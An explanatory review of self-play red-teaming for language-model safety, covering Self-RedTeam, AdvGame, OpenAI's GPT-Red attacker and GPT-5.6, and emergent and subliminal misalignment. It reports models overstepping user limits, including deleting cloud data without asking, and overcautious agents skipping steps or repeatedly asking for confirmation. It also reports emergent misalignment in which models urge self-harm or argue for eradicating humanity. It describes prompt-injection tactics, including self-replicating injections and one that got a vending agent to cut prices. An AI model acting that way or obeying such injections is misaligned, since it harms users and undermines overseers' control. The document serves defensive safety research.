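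An attacker that trains against a single unchanging defender learns that defender's weaknesses. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), 86% of the attacks against a fixed defender used the same tactic, often presenting the request as part of a disinformation campaign even when the original request had nothing to do with one. When the defender learned alongside the attacker, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks.

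Fixed attacks also become less useful once a defender has trained on them. Ge and colleagues tested a method that uses a computer search to find a string of nonsense characters that makes a model more likely to answer a request when added to the end of it. This method caused more unsafe answers than any other in the first round, but it was much less effective after the defender's first safety training.

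Updating both models in rounds, as in MART, helps with this. Self-play updates them continuously.

### Self-play and its guarantee

In Self-RedTeam, a method developed by Liu and colleagues, one model plays both attacker and defender. The model receives equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests and, as the attacker, rewrites half of each kind to make them harder to judge. It then answers all the requests as the defender. The attacker is rewarded when the defender gives a harmful answer or refuses a harmless request, so a defender that refused everything would lose half of the time.

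They present this as a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. Let r be the defender's reward, which is −1 for an unsafe reply, 0 for a plain refusal and positive for a reply that is both safe and helpful. The attacker picks prompts to make r small, and the defender picks replies to make it large:

min over attackers, max over defenders, of the average r

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on by changing its own. Liu and colleagues prove that at equilibrium, the defender replies safely to every possible prompt. The proof is short:

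1. Suppose that some prompt still gets an unsafe reply.
2. The attacker could send that prompt every time, which would hold the defender's average reward to −1.
3. The attacker is already doing as well as it can, so the average at equilibrium must be −1.
4. But the defender could refuse everything and get 0. It could therefore improve, which contradicts the definition of an equilibrium.

This proof is a good reason to train both sides, but it is weak evidence that any particular trained model is safe. "Safe" means whatever the judge rates as safe, and the proof assumes that the attacker can find any prompt that works. Real training also stops well short of equilibrium. After self-play, the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 still gave harmful answers to about half of the requests in WildJailbreak.

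### Why the game need not be zero-sum

AdvGame uses two separate models and different rewards. It argues that a zero-sum game makes the attacker's task too easy. If a prompt confuses the defender into writing gibberish, the defender has failed, so the attacker wins without getting anything harmful, and the defender then trains on the wrong problem.

Their solution is to reward the attacker for a specific kind of mistake. If the original request is harmful, the attacker wants an answer and the defender should offer a safe alternative. If the request is harmless, the attacker wants the defender to avoid answering it. A simplified version of the rewards for a harmful request looks like this:

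| Defender's reply | Defender | Attacker, zero-sum | Attacker, AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe alternative | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmful answer | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The attacker gets the same reward for gibberish as for a harmful answer in the zero-sum column, but in the last column it gets a reward only for the harmful answer.

The argument is sound for a judge that grades overall quality, but it applies less directly to Self-RedTeam, whose judge scores only harm and refusal. Gibberish in reply to a harmless request would probably earn the defender full marks, since it is neither harmful nor a refusal. Liu and colleagues found that training on the game alone made models worse at ordinary conversation. The 14-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model's score on AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, fell from 36.9 to 21.0. Adding examples of good answers to the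 training raised the score to 38.1, but it also raised the share of harmful answers on WildJailbreak from 27% to 37%.

Researchers also disagree about whether the attacker and defender should share weights. Using one model for both roles saves memory, but AdvGame argues that a model able to write harmful attacks when prompted cannot be a safe defender. The safety tests don't settle this, because they mostly measure how a model answers harmful requests, not whether a user could get it to attack another model.

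### What self-play achieved

Both teams trained the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 and the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1. The first three rows show how often the models gave harmful answers to disguised requests, before and after training. DAN is a collection of role-play jailbreaks that people have shared online.

| | Qwen2.5, Self-RedTeam | Qwen2.5, AdvGame | Llama 3.1, Self-RedTeam | Llama 3.1, AdvGame |
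|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 86.4% → 48.9% | 69.6% → 8.5% | 67.5% → 21.4% | 58.6% → 6.4% |
| HarmBench | 27.8% → 16.1% | 31.6% → 4.7% | 25.9% → 14.4% | 25.0% → 7.4% |
| DAN | 39.0% → 22.2% | 36.3% → 10.3% | 54.0% → 23.9% | 49.3% → 42.0% |
| Harmless WildJailbreak requests answered | 99.2% → 97.9% | 100% → 94.4% | 98.4% → 93.6% | 98.8% → 69.9% |
| AlpacaEval 2 score | 33.4 → 34.9 | 29.9 → 27.6 | 24.7 → 21.4 | 29.9 → 32.8 |

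The largest improvement Liu and colleagues report, 95%, comes from Llama's answers to undisguised harmful requests, only 6.3% of which were unsafe before training. Across all their tests of harmful requests, the average improvement for the four safety-trained models was between 33% and 45%. Their method was less effective against attacks that develop over a conversation. An automated attacker of this kind succeeded against Qwen2.5 in 88% of cases before training and 80% after.

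AdvGame reduced harmful answers more in most of these tests, but its Llama model also refused or avoided almost a third of harmless requests written to look like jailbreaks. The researchers blame a weak attacker, which wrote too few convincing harmless requests for the defender to learn from. On XSTest, whose questions are not written to look like jailbreaks, the same model became slightly more likely to answer.

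The comparison between the two methods isn't entirely fair. AdvGame had up to 48 hours on 16 graphics processors, while a typical Self-RedTeam run took two to four hours on four processors. AdvGame therefore had as much as 50 to 100 times the computing time, and some of its advantage may come from longer training.

In one AdvGame experiment, the defender improved greatly even though the Qwen attacker learned only to write prompts in the right format, not to make them more effective. The defender's rate of harmful answers fell to 5.1% on HarmBench and 16.6% on WildJailbreak. With a trained attacker, the HarmBench rate was almost the same, but the WildJailbreak rate was lower, at 8.5%. Removing a technique that smooths out changes during training hurt the defender more, raising its WildJailbreak rate to 49.5%.

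Liu and colleagues found something similar on the 14-billion-weight Qwen2.5. Training the defender on a fixed set of prompts reduced harmful answers on WildJailbreak from 74% to 51%, and self-play reduced them to 37%. On DAN, the two methods did equally well. A skilled attacker therefore seems to make the defender safer, but much of the benefit comes from training on disguised requests of any kind.

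### A general-purpose attacker

The attacker can also be useful for testing models it didn't train with. AdvGame's Qwen attacker got the original Qwen2.5 to comply with 56% of HarmBench's harmful requests when it had ten tries at each. Two well-known automated methods, which revise each attack in response to the defender's replies, succeeded on 45% and 49%.

Most attackers, however, learn from judges that recognise only familiar kinds of harmful content. In April 2026, Padmakumar and colleagues at NVIDIA reported an attempt to train an attacker that could pursue any goal a tester described in words, including newer concerns such as malware and data theft. A larger model turned each goal into specific examples, ways of disguising the request and criteria for judging success, producing about 36,000 training instructions for the attacker. The attacker was Qwen3-8B, a safety-trained model, whereas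 AdvGame had used an uncensored Llama because the standard version refused to write attacks.

The best version succeeded 85% of the time on the kinds of goals it had trained on, compared with 34% for Qwen3-8B without the extra training. On unseen goals, it succeeded 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the original Qwen3-8B. Another version, trained against a different defender, reached 38% on the unseen goals.

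The attacker had therefore learned something general, but most of its improvement was specific to the goals it had practised. The exact gap in success between practised and new goals is uncertain because a language model judged the practised goals and fixed computer checks judged the new ones. Some new goals had a success rate of zero because the generated instructions no longer matched what the checks tested for. Overfitting also contributed, since success on some new goals peaked before training ended.

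Trained attacks were slightly less varied than untrained ones. Adding a reward for variety sometimes improved both variety and success on new goals, but caused other training runs to fail completely. Padmakumar and colleagues did not test whether training on these attacks would make a defender safer, leaving that for future work.

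## How much robustness did OpenAI's GPT-Red buy?

In July 2026 OpenAI reported a self-play project much larger than AdvGame or Self-RedTeam. It used about as much computing power as the reinforcement-learning stage of one of OpenAI's recent commercial releases. Wallace and colleagues call it the largest documented safety training run, though they give no absolute figure for the computing power used.

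The resulting attacker, GPT-Red, mainly writes direct and indirect prompt injections. In a direct injection, a user tries to override higher-ranking instructions, such as a developer's rule never to reveal a PIN. Indirect injections arrive in outside material, such as an email. They are the bigger worry for agents because the victim is the user, who may never see the text that caused the harm.

### How the training worked

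OpenAI already had a large stock of tasks for teaching its models to search the web, handle email and write code. The researchers turned these into attack scenarios by giving the attacker one place to interfere. A round of training went roughly like this:

1. The system picks a task, a defender, a goal for the attacker (such as sending private data to an outside server) and the place where the attack will go.
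2. GPT-Red drafts attacks and tries them on the defender, often seeing everything the defender did in response.
3. GPT-Red submits a final version. Automatic checks reject it, with no reward, if it breaks the rules of the scenario.
4. The system inserts a valid attack into the task, and the defender carries on from there.
5. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal. The defender earns one for ignoring the attack and finishing the user's task.

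The rules let GPT-Red change a single tool response or a few unprivileged files. It could replace one search result, for example, but it couldn't change how the search tool works or edit the file that holds the user's standing instructions. Without these limits, GPT-Red could win by changing things no real outsider can reach, and the defender would train against attacks that couldn't happen.

The defender also can't earn its full reward by refusing to open any email, because the reward depends on finishing its task as well as resisting injections. As in AdvGame, the attacker's and defender's rewards aren't exact opposites.

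GPT-Red faced many defenders, including OpenAI's most robust earlier models up to GPT-5.5. In preliminary runs with only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of tricks. The researchers then trained an early attacker against nine fixed models and replayed the attacks that had beaten one model against the other eight. The replayed attacks didn't always work, which suggests the attacker had learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses.

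Letting the defenders learn seems to have helped too, as it had in Self-RedTeam. Attackers whose defenders never changed did worse against other models.

### Skill or repeated tries?

The most quoted result comes from a rerun of a public competition. Gray Swan, a security company, had invited people to attack 13 leading models with indirect prompt injections in 41 scenarios. Over three weeks, 464 participants made more than 272,000 attempts, and 8,648 (about 3%) succeeded. An attack counted as a success only if the agent did something harmful and hid it from the user.

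OpenAI rebuilt the scenarios internally and had GPT-Red attack GPT-5.1 in them. GPT-Red had not been trained on the scenarios or the goals. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human attackers, according to OpenAI's announcement.

Part of the 71-point gap between GPT-Red and people comes from being able to query the defender, rather than from training in attack. Wallace and colleagues gave the same job to GPT-5.5, the model GPT-Red started from. When GPT-5.5 wrote a single attack without access to the defender, it did about as well as people. When it could test drafts on the defender and revise them, it did much better. GPT-Red did better still, even with the same number of queries, and it also tended to make more queries.

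The human figure may also understate what people can do. It seems to come from single finished attacks, while GPT-Red could keep revising its attacks until one worked on GPT-5.1. Wallace and colleagues warn against concluding that GPT-Red is generally better than human attackers, since people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it doesn't produce.

An experiment with an untrained attacker shows why querying helps so much. The attacker either made independent attempts or revised its attack after seeing each reply. For the same number of queries, revising broke more cases, and its advantage grew with the number of queries.

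A smaller test better isolates the effect of training. GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 each tried to make a coding agent leak data in ten scenarios that GPT-Red hadn't trained on. Both could use the same tools and carry lessons from one scenario to the next, and each had three runs. They made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red went on to succeed in harder ones. Ten scenarios is a small sample, but query access can't explain this difference. Training seems to have helped mainly against hard targets, which matter most for a developer whose models already resist simple attacks.

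OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on a working product, an AI agent from Andon Labs that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red achieved all three of its goals against the live agent. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, to order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order. The simulation closely matched the real system, an advantage that few outside attackers would have. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses, and tests of new safeguards were under way in July.

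### What GPT-5.6 gained

Once GPT-Red was finished, OpenAI used it to write injections for the training of GPT-5.6, which comes in three versions called Sol, Terra and Luna. The researchers kept some material out of that training so that they could test GPT-5.6 on it:

| Test of GPT-5.6 | What was new to the model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's strongest attacks | The half that had worked most often (GPT-5.6 trained only on the weaker half) | Resisted more than 50%, and up to 89%, across these three tests |
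| New datasets | One whole dataset from each area, such as web search | Same range |
| Coding agents | The entire area | Same range |
| Competition rerun, with GPT-Red attacking | The scenarios | Under 4% of attempts succeeded |
| Competition attacks written by people | The scenarios and the attacks | Resisted all of them, after correction of one grading error |
| Direct injections by GPT-Red | The scenarios | 0.05% of attempts succeeded (Sol) |

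The first three tests are the most demanding, and GPT-5.6 did worst on them. Splitting the attacks by strength meant that it had to resist stronger attacks than any it had trained on. Leaving coding out of training tests whether resistance learned from emails and web pages carries over to a different kind of work. It largely did, but the model still failed on a substantial share of these attacks. The true share may be somewhat smaller, because grading errors and ambiguous cases sometimes make a perfect score impossible.

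TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives the exact figures for the competition rerun as 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. Sol is the largest of the three, so this resistance doesn't seem to depend on size.

OpenAI calculated these figures per query to the defender, whereas the 84% is a share of scenarios, so together they don't show that GPT-Red's success rate fell from 84% to under 4%. At a success rate of 3.77% per attempt, 20 independent attempts would break 54% of scenarios, though the true share is probably lower because successes are likely to cluster in a few weak scenarios.

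On the other hand, OpenAI ran the test without the extra safeguards its products add around its models, and few real attackers can practice on the exact model they want to fool. Neither figure is an estimate of how often attacks on real users succeed.

The largest improvement was against direct injections that imitate the defender's own written reasoning, so that the model treats the attacker's instruction as a conclusion it has already reached. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these attacks and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. GPT-5.1 scored so low partly because the attacks came from an attacker that had specialised in this method, which an early version of GPT-Red had found to work well on models of that generation. Any test built from attacks that beat the old models will make the next model look good. A fairer comparison may be with OpenAI's best model from four months earlier. GPT-5.6 Sol failed one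 sixth as often as that model on OpenAI's hardest test of direct injections.

### Did GPT-Red cause the improvement?

GPT-5.6 differs from its predecessors in many ways, and Wallace and colleagues don't compare it with a version trained without GPT-Red's attacks. That comparison would have been the most direct test, but very expensive.

OpenAI ran a controlled experiment on a smaller scale. It trained three copies of a smaller GPT-5 model, each against a different attacker. All three attackers began as helpful-only models. Two stayed fixed, one of which could query the defender, and the third learned through self-play. The defender facing the self-play attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust against new direct injections. This is good evidence that a trained attacker produces a better defender, at least for direct injections. The experiment didn't measure how much of GPT-5.6's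 improvement came from GPT-Red.

The pattern of the gains also suggests that GPT-Red contributed to them. GPT-Red had less training on attacks that use images, attacks that develop over several turns of conversation, and jailbreaks. If its attacks were responsible for the improvement, GPT-5.6 should have gained less in these areas. In OpenAI's test of multi-turn jailbreaks, GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as its recent predecessors, whereas a general improvement that made the model harder to fool would probably have helped against jailbreaks too. This evidence is modest, because OpenAI was still revising that test and describes its results as directional.

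The gains are also hard to attribute to GPT-Red because it had precursors. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an earlier use of reinforcement learning to find weaknesses in the company's browser agent. Such attackers began to supply training data for OpenAI's main models with GPT-5.2, according to the Wallace paper, or with GPT-5.3, according to OpenAI's post on GPT-Red.

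The discrepancy affects how we read OpenAI's older tests, which use fixed sets of known attacks. These are the shares of attacks that each model resisted:

| Fixed test | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connected services, such as email | 64.9% | 97.1% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Web search and function calls | 42.3% | 56.8% | 69.7% | – | 91.0% |

On the first test, almost all of the improvement came with GPT-5.2. The precursors' attacks may have contributed if they were already part of that model's training. If they were first used to train GPT-5.3, OpenAI had nearly solved the test without them. Either way, there was little room for improvement by the time GPT-Red existed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that the version of GPT-5.6 Sol put into ChatGPT in August also scored 100%, the same as the original GPT-5.5 Instant.

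The second test is more useful because its attacks are stronger and it left more room for improvement. The failure rate fell from 30.3% for GPT-5.4 to 9.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large drop, but it also includes the effects of everything else that changed over two generations.

### Grading a defence with its own attacker

Most of the evidence for GPT-5.6's robustness comes from attacks by GPT-Red, which also wrote attacks used to train the model. The test attacks are new, but they probably resemble the ones in training. A good result could therefore mean that GPT-5.6 has learned to ignore untrusted instructions in general, or that it has learned to recognise how GPT-Red writes them.

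The held-out material only partly answers this. Tests with new scenarios and stronger attacks show that the model didn't just memorise examples, but the attacks still came from the same source. In the competition rerun, GPT-Red could adapt each attack to GPT-5.6's replies, which made the rerun a tougher test than a fixed list of attacks. But GPT-Red had finished training before GPT-5.6 learned to resist it. To find out what an equally determined attacker could do now, OpenAI would have to resume GPT-Red's training with the finished GPT-5.6 as its target.

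In the small self-play runs, the attacker's success rate dropped whenever the defender learned to resist its current method and recovered when the attacker found a new one. There is no obvious reason to think this cycle had ended when GPT-5.6 went on sale. OpenAI also acknowledges in its announcement that further self-play turned up new threats that can break existing models.

The human-written attacks avoid the problem of a shared source, so the 100% result is reassuring. But people wrote them in 2025 to beat the models of the time, and nobody revised them in response to GPT-5.6. Defences that looked strong against fixed attacks have often failed once attackers could adapt to them. There was also limited room for improvement if human attackers had succeeded in only 13% of scenarios against GPT-5.1.

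Two of OpenAI's own tests suggest that GPT-Red is not a worst case. Sol failed on 9.0% of the fixed attacks involving web search and function calls, but on only 3.77% of GPT-Red's attempts in the competition scenarios. The tests use different tasks and may differ in difficulty, so the figures can't show which attacks are better. Still, a model can have a low failure rate against GPT-Red and a higher one against something else.

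There seem to be few outside tests of GPT-5.6. TechRepublic pointed out in August that the results came from OpenAI's own evaluations and that independent testing was still needed. Gray Swan's competition offers an outside comparison for older models, with attack success rates ranging from 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder reports that in a later Gray Swan test, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

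These figures aren't comparable with OpenAI's, because the attackers, scenarios and counting rules differ. But Claude Opus 4.5 reached its low rate months before OpenAI announced GPT-Red. Developers can evidently make a model quite resistant to human-written injections without GPT-Red, so GPT-Red's value must lie in the harder attacks that people and fixed tests miss. Nearly all the evidence on those attacks comes from OpenAI.

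### Refusals and side effects

A model can become harder to attack by refusing more, as AdvGame's Llama model did. OpenAI says it checked for this with general ability tests and over-refusal tests, and that all normal capabilities were unaffected. This is plausible because the defender was rewarded for finishing the task. However, neither the paper nor the announcement gives over-refusal figures, so readers can't check the size of any effect.

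Over-refusal is also harder to define for indirect injections than for ordinary requests, because users often want an agent to follow instructions that someone else wrote. A programmer may ask it to install software by following the steps in a downloaded file, and those steps are untrusted text that contains commands. An overcautious agent might skip some of the steps or repeatedly stop to ask for confirmation. Tests such as XSTest would not detect this.

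A model that resists outsiders' instructions may still overstep its user's limits. In OpenAI's simulations of its internal coding work, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond what the user had intended more often than GPT-5.5 did, although such behaviour remained rare. The more serious cases included models deleting cloud data without asking. None of this would count as a failure in an injection test, since no attacker was involved.

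### The models after GPT-5.6

OpenAI continued the approach with its next generation of models. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to GPT-Red's indirect injections rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the failure rate fell by a factor of about 18. Resistance to direct injections reached 99.99%. GPT-6 Sol, which followed later in September, scored only 97.13% on indirect injections (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). If OpenAI used the same test for both, GPT-6 Sol fails nearly 14 times as often as Astra and is only slightly better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

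Scores on the GPT-Red tests are so close to 100% that the tests are becoming too easy to be useful, as the fixed tests they replaced did. OpenAI has retired both of the older injection tests because recent models score too well on them. A score of 99.99% for direct injections leaves almost no room to measure improvement, and further progress will need a stronger attacker.

OpenAI has newer attackers than GPT-Red. It tested Astra's resistance to jailbreaks with what it calls its latest internal red-teaming attackers, but didn't name a successor to GPT-Red. Half of the prompts in its fixed jailbreak test came from an attacker that had supplied no training data, a design change that addresses the shared-source problem. In a second test, the attackers could adapt over several turns and were, according to OpenAI, quite different from the ones used in training. Astra improved on earlier models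 in that test too.

This is better evidence of general robustness than anything OpenAI published about GPT-5.6, but it concerns jailbreaks rather than prompt injections. The internal injection tests for Astra still relied on GPT-Red. OpenAI also ran injection tests with Gray Swan, which added attacks from outside the company, but these tests are less independent than ones that outsiders design and publish themselves.

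In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that GPT-Red had also produced prompt injections that copy themselves, as Cross (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*. Simulated agents that read one of these injections passed it on in their own emails and files, much as a computer worm spreads. OpenAI saw no effects outside the simulation and said it would train future models to resist such attacks. None of the success rates above measure this danger, because they count each attack on each agent separately. If every compromised agent passed an injection on to 100 others, a failure rate of 3.77% would mean that each one compromised nearly four more on average, enough for the injection to keep spreading. At Astra's 0.21%, the average would be about 0.2, and the outbreak would soon die out.

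## Can harmful traits pass into the model being protected?

GPT-Red, a harmful model built from GPT-5.5, helped to shape GPT-5.6, the related model it was supposed to protect. One concern is that harmful traits could pass into the protected model, either through what a harmful model writes or through the data researchers collected to build it. Two findings from 2025 support this concern. Bad behaviour learned in narrow training can spread to unrelated questions, which is called emergent misalignment, and a model can pick up another model's traits from data that seems unrelated to them.

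### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment by fine-tuning GPT-4o only on insecure code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model, when asked questions unrelated to programming, then told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for eradicating humanity. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect did not appear when the code was secure, or when the insecure code was given an educational purpose. The examples' implied purpose therefore seems to matter as well as their content.

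The early results were messy. Among models with public weights, the clearest case was a Qwen coding model that gave misaligned answers only 6% of the time and incoherent ones 33% of the time. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, got a much cleaner effect by replacing the code with bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports:

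| Model and training | Misaligned answers | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Coder, 32 billion weights, insecure code | 6% | 67% |
| Qwen, 32 billion, harmful advice | 18–39% | Over 99% |
| Qwen, 14 billion, harmful advice, all weights trained | Up to 36% | Over 98% |
| Qwen, 14 billion, harmful advice, one rank-1 adapter | 9.5–21.5% | Over 99.5% |
| Llama, 1 billion, harmful advice | Up to 9% | 95% |

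GPT-4o judged the answers to eight open-ended questions. Most of the misaligned answers were not about the subject the model was trained on. For the model trained on sports advice, 90% were not about sport.

A reader of the post objected that bad medical advice and bad relationship advice are not very different, since in both someone asks what to do and gets a harmful answer. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*. They trained models on harmful answers in three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). Misalignment spread easily between subjects but less easily between tasks.

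The percentages also depend on how researchers measure them. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* reports that longer test questions substantially change the measured rate. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost at once mostly because of the length of the answers in the training data.

Domingues and colleagues built a larger test, with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misbehaviour, and used it on eight models and 13 training sets. They still found the basic effect, while copies trained on the same prompts with good answers showed almost no misalignment. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misbehaviour could misbehave in quite different ways.

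### An anti-expert with one fault

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a copy of an assistant on dangerous medical advice, planning to subtract its predictions. The developer wants a model with one fault, but may get one that is also deceitful or hostile. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to keep the harm narrow by changing how the learning rate rose and fell during training. They tested 29 schedules on one model and one subject, and none improved behaviour elsewhere while fitting the harmful data equally well. A single rank-1 adapter was enough to cause broad misalignment, so making the harmful part tiny doesn't solve the problem either.

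Training a model to comply with harmful requests in one subject can also weaken its refusals in another. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a Qwen coding model on 300 general harmful requests with compliant answers. The model then complied with 92% to 98% of requests in three tests of harmful coding, more than it did after training on harmful code.

This breadth need not be bad for subtraction, because subtracting a broadly malicious anti-expert would push the main model away from malice in general. But the correction becomes less precise, since it now includes changes that nobody chose and that a test of medical advice alone wouldn't show. SafeMoE is more exposed because it adds the effects of its harmful adapters instead of subtracting them. DExperts may be less affected than either, since its GPT-2 models only continue text and most of the evidence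 on emergent misalignment comes from assistants.

The training data can also spread separately from the harmful model. When Turner and colleagues published their harmful datasets as plain text, readers warned that web scrapers might collect them for training future models. The readers thought harm was unlikely, but the researchers compressed the files to keep simple scrapers out and began work on a tool for sharing such data more safely.

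### Traits that travel through unrelated data

Alex Cloud and colleagues described the second effect, subliminal learning, in 2025 and published the work in *Nature* in April 2026. Their basic experiment has four steps:

1. Tell a "teacher" model that it loves owls, and have it continue sequences of numbers.
2. Discard any output that contains something other than numbers.
3. Fine-tune a "student" model on what is left, without mentioning owls.
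4. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

*LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (Nature Asia, 2026) reports that a GPT-4.1 student trained on numbers generated by a GPT-4.1 teacher named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% when the teacher had no favourite. The preference also passed through code. When the teacher was misaligned, the student gave harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

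The effect occurred mainly when teacher and student were the same underlying model. Scientific American compares a network to pins joined by strings, where pulling one string into the teacher's position drags others along with it. A simplified calculation shows why a shared start matters. Let the student have weights θ and the teacher θ + τ, where τ is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. On any input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about Jτ, where J measures how the output responds to each weight. One training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by

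Δ = η JᵀJτ

where η is the step size. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

τ · Δ = η |Jτ|² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so imitating the teacher never moves the student away from the teacher along τ, whatever the input is about. The argument fails for unrelated models, because the difference between their weights is neither small nor mainly about the trait. It also doesn't establish how much of the trait will appear in the student's behaviour.

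In practice, how well traits transfer varies a great deal. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that in public models the effect depended on the size, or rank, of the adapter. Between copies of Qwen2.5, a love of cats passed best at rank 8 and a love of eagles at rank 64, but neither passed when the researchers trained all the weights. The surrounding text mattered just as much. One Qwen student was trained under a system prompt that called it ChatGPT. It later mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under that prompt, but in only 0.9% under Qwen's own prompt. Llama 3.1 showed no effect.

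Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is too fragile to pass on traits reliably. That may not hold for GPT-4.1, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) also reports the effect in Pythia-160M, a small model that only continues text and has not been trained as an assistant. The results varied widely with the teacher's training settings.

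The experiments by Askin and colleagues bear more directly on the worry about safety work, because the trait was misalignment. They made each teacher by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 on one kind of harmful answer, then used it to teach fresh copies of the original model on either ordinary prompts or maths problems. In the first two methods below, a filter removed misaligned answers to the ordinary prompts before training. The original model was misaligned 6.7% of the time, and the teachers averaged 83.3%.

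| How the student learned | Misaligned after ordinary prompts | Misaligned after maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| Imitated the teacher's answers | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Matched the teacher's probabilities for every possible token | 71.5% | 31.8% |
| Wrote its own answers, with the teacher scoring each token | 67.2% | 24.5% |

In the last row, the student never trained on text the teacher had written. Discarding the student's own misaligned answers before each update also didn't prevent the transfer. A developer who checks only the text could therefore miss the problem.

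These results seem to conflict with the number experiments, which found no effect in Llama. Ordinary text can probably convey misalignment in more ways than number sequences can convey a love of wolves. Askin and colleagues also trained adapters, so their work doesn't show whether training all the weights would prevent the transfer. They found that an aligned teacher could reverse the transfer, returning misaligned students close to their original behaviour.

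### Text to imitate and attacks to resist

Most attacker models don't teach in any of these ways. Their attacks go into the defender's input, and training adjusts how the defender replies. The two kinds of training raise different quantities:

imitation: log p(attack)

resistance: reward × log p(reply | attack)

The first expression makes the defender more likely to write the attack, while the second makes it more likely to reply well to the attack. Nothing in the second expression moves the defender's predictions towards the attacker's, so the calculation for teachers and students doesn't apply to it.

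Two findings support this distinction. In tests by Domingues and colleagues, models trained on good answers to the same prompts stayed aligned, so the harm came from the answers. Askin and colleagues had an aligned teacher supervise a misaligned student on the same data that had caused the misalignment, and the student still recovered. The model that supplied the training signal mattered more than the text the signal was applied to.

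The source of the training signal therefore deserves more attention than the source of the attacks. GPT-Red's defenders learned from rewards, and GPT-Red did not score their replies token by token. Developers would have much more reason to expect transfer if they used a helpful-only model, or an attacker from the same family, as a token-by-token teacher or to write harmless-looking answers for the assistant to imitate. UniDetox is an exception among imitation methods because training on its text moves the model's weights away from toxicity.

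Nobody appears to have tested directly whether a model that learns to resist a closely related model's attacks also picks up its traits. Wallace and colleagues report no such test for GPT-5.6. They mixed ordinary training tasks into GPT-Red's training, partly to keep it honest, and this may have limited how misaligned it became. GPT-5.6 Sol tends to overstep its users' limits more than GPT-5.5 did, but too much else changed between the two models for this to be good evidence of transfer.

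Researchers could test this directly with a fairly simple experiment. They could train some copies of a defender on attacks from a related model and other copies on equally strong attacks from an unrelated model, then check both groups for broad misalignment.

The closest evidence comes from Self-RedTeam, Liu and colleagues' method in which attacker and defender share weights. If attack training easily spoiled a defender, the damage should appear with this method, but it did not appear on undisguised harmful requests in HarmBench. A Llama model that began with its refusals removed went from answering 75% of these requests to answering 5%. The 14-billion-weight Qwen2.5 answered 0.5% of them whether it had trained in both roles or only as a defender.

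This is reassuring about refusals. But a model can refuse harmful requests and still give malicious answers to innocent questions, and the safety tests for Self-RedTeam mostly didn't cover that.

### Attaching the harm during training

A harmful component can also keep harm out of a model. Companies that let customers fine-tune their assistants risk having the customers' data destroy the refusals. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Making Harmful Behaviors Unlearnable for Large Language Models*, proposed a defence called security vectors:

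1. Train a LoRA adapter on harmful examples until the assistant complies with harmful requests.
2. Freeze the adapter and leave it attached while fine-tuning the assistant's main weights on the customer's data.
3. Remove the adapter before anyone uses the assistant.

The method works because a model learns less from text it already predicts well. In ordinary fine-tuning, the upward push on the correct token's logit is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If an assistant gives the next token of a harmful answer a probability of 2%, the push is 0.98. If the adapter raises the probability to 98%, the push falls to 0.02, so the main weights change little. The adapter has less effect on harmless material, so the assistant can still learn from it.

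Zhou and colleagues tested an adapter made from 100 harmful examples on the 7-billion-weight Llama-2 chat model. The table gives the share of answers to harmful requests that GPT-3.5 rated as harmful as possible, averaged over three test sets:

| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the adapter attached |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 23% | 0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 47% | 0% |
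| 1,000 harmful examples | 55% | 0% |
| Invented personal profiles (harmless) | 4% | 0% |

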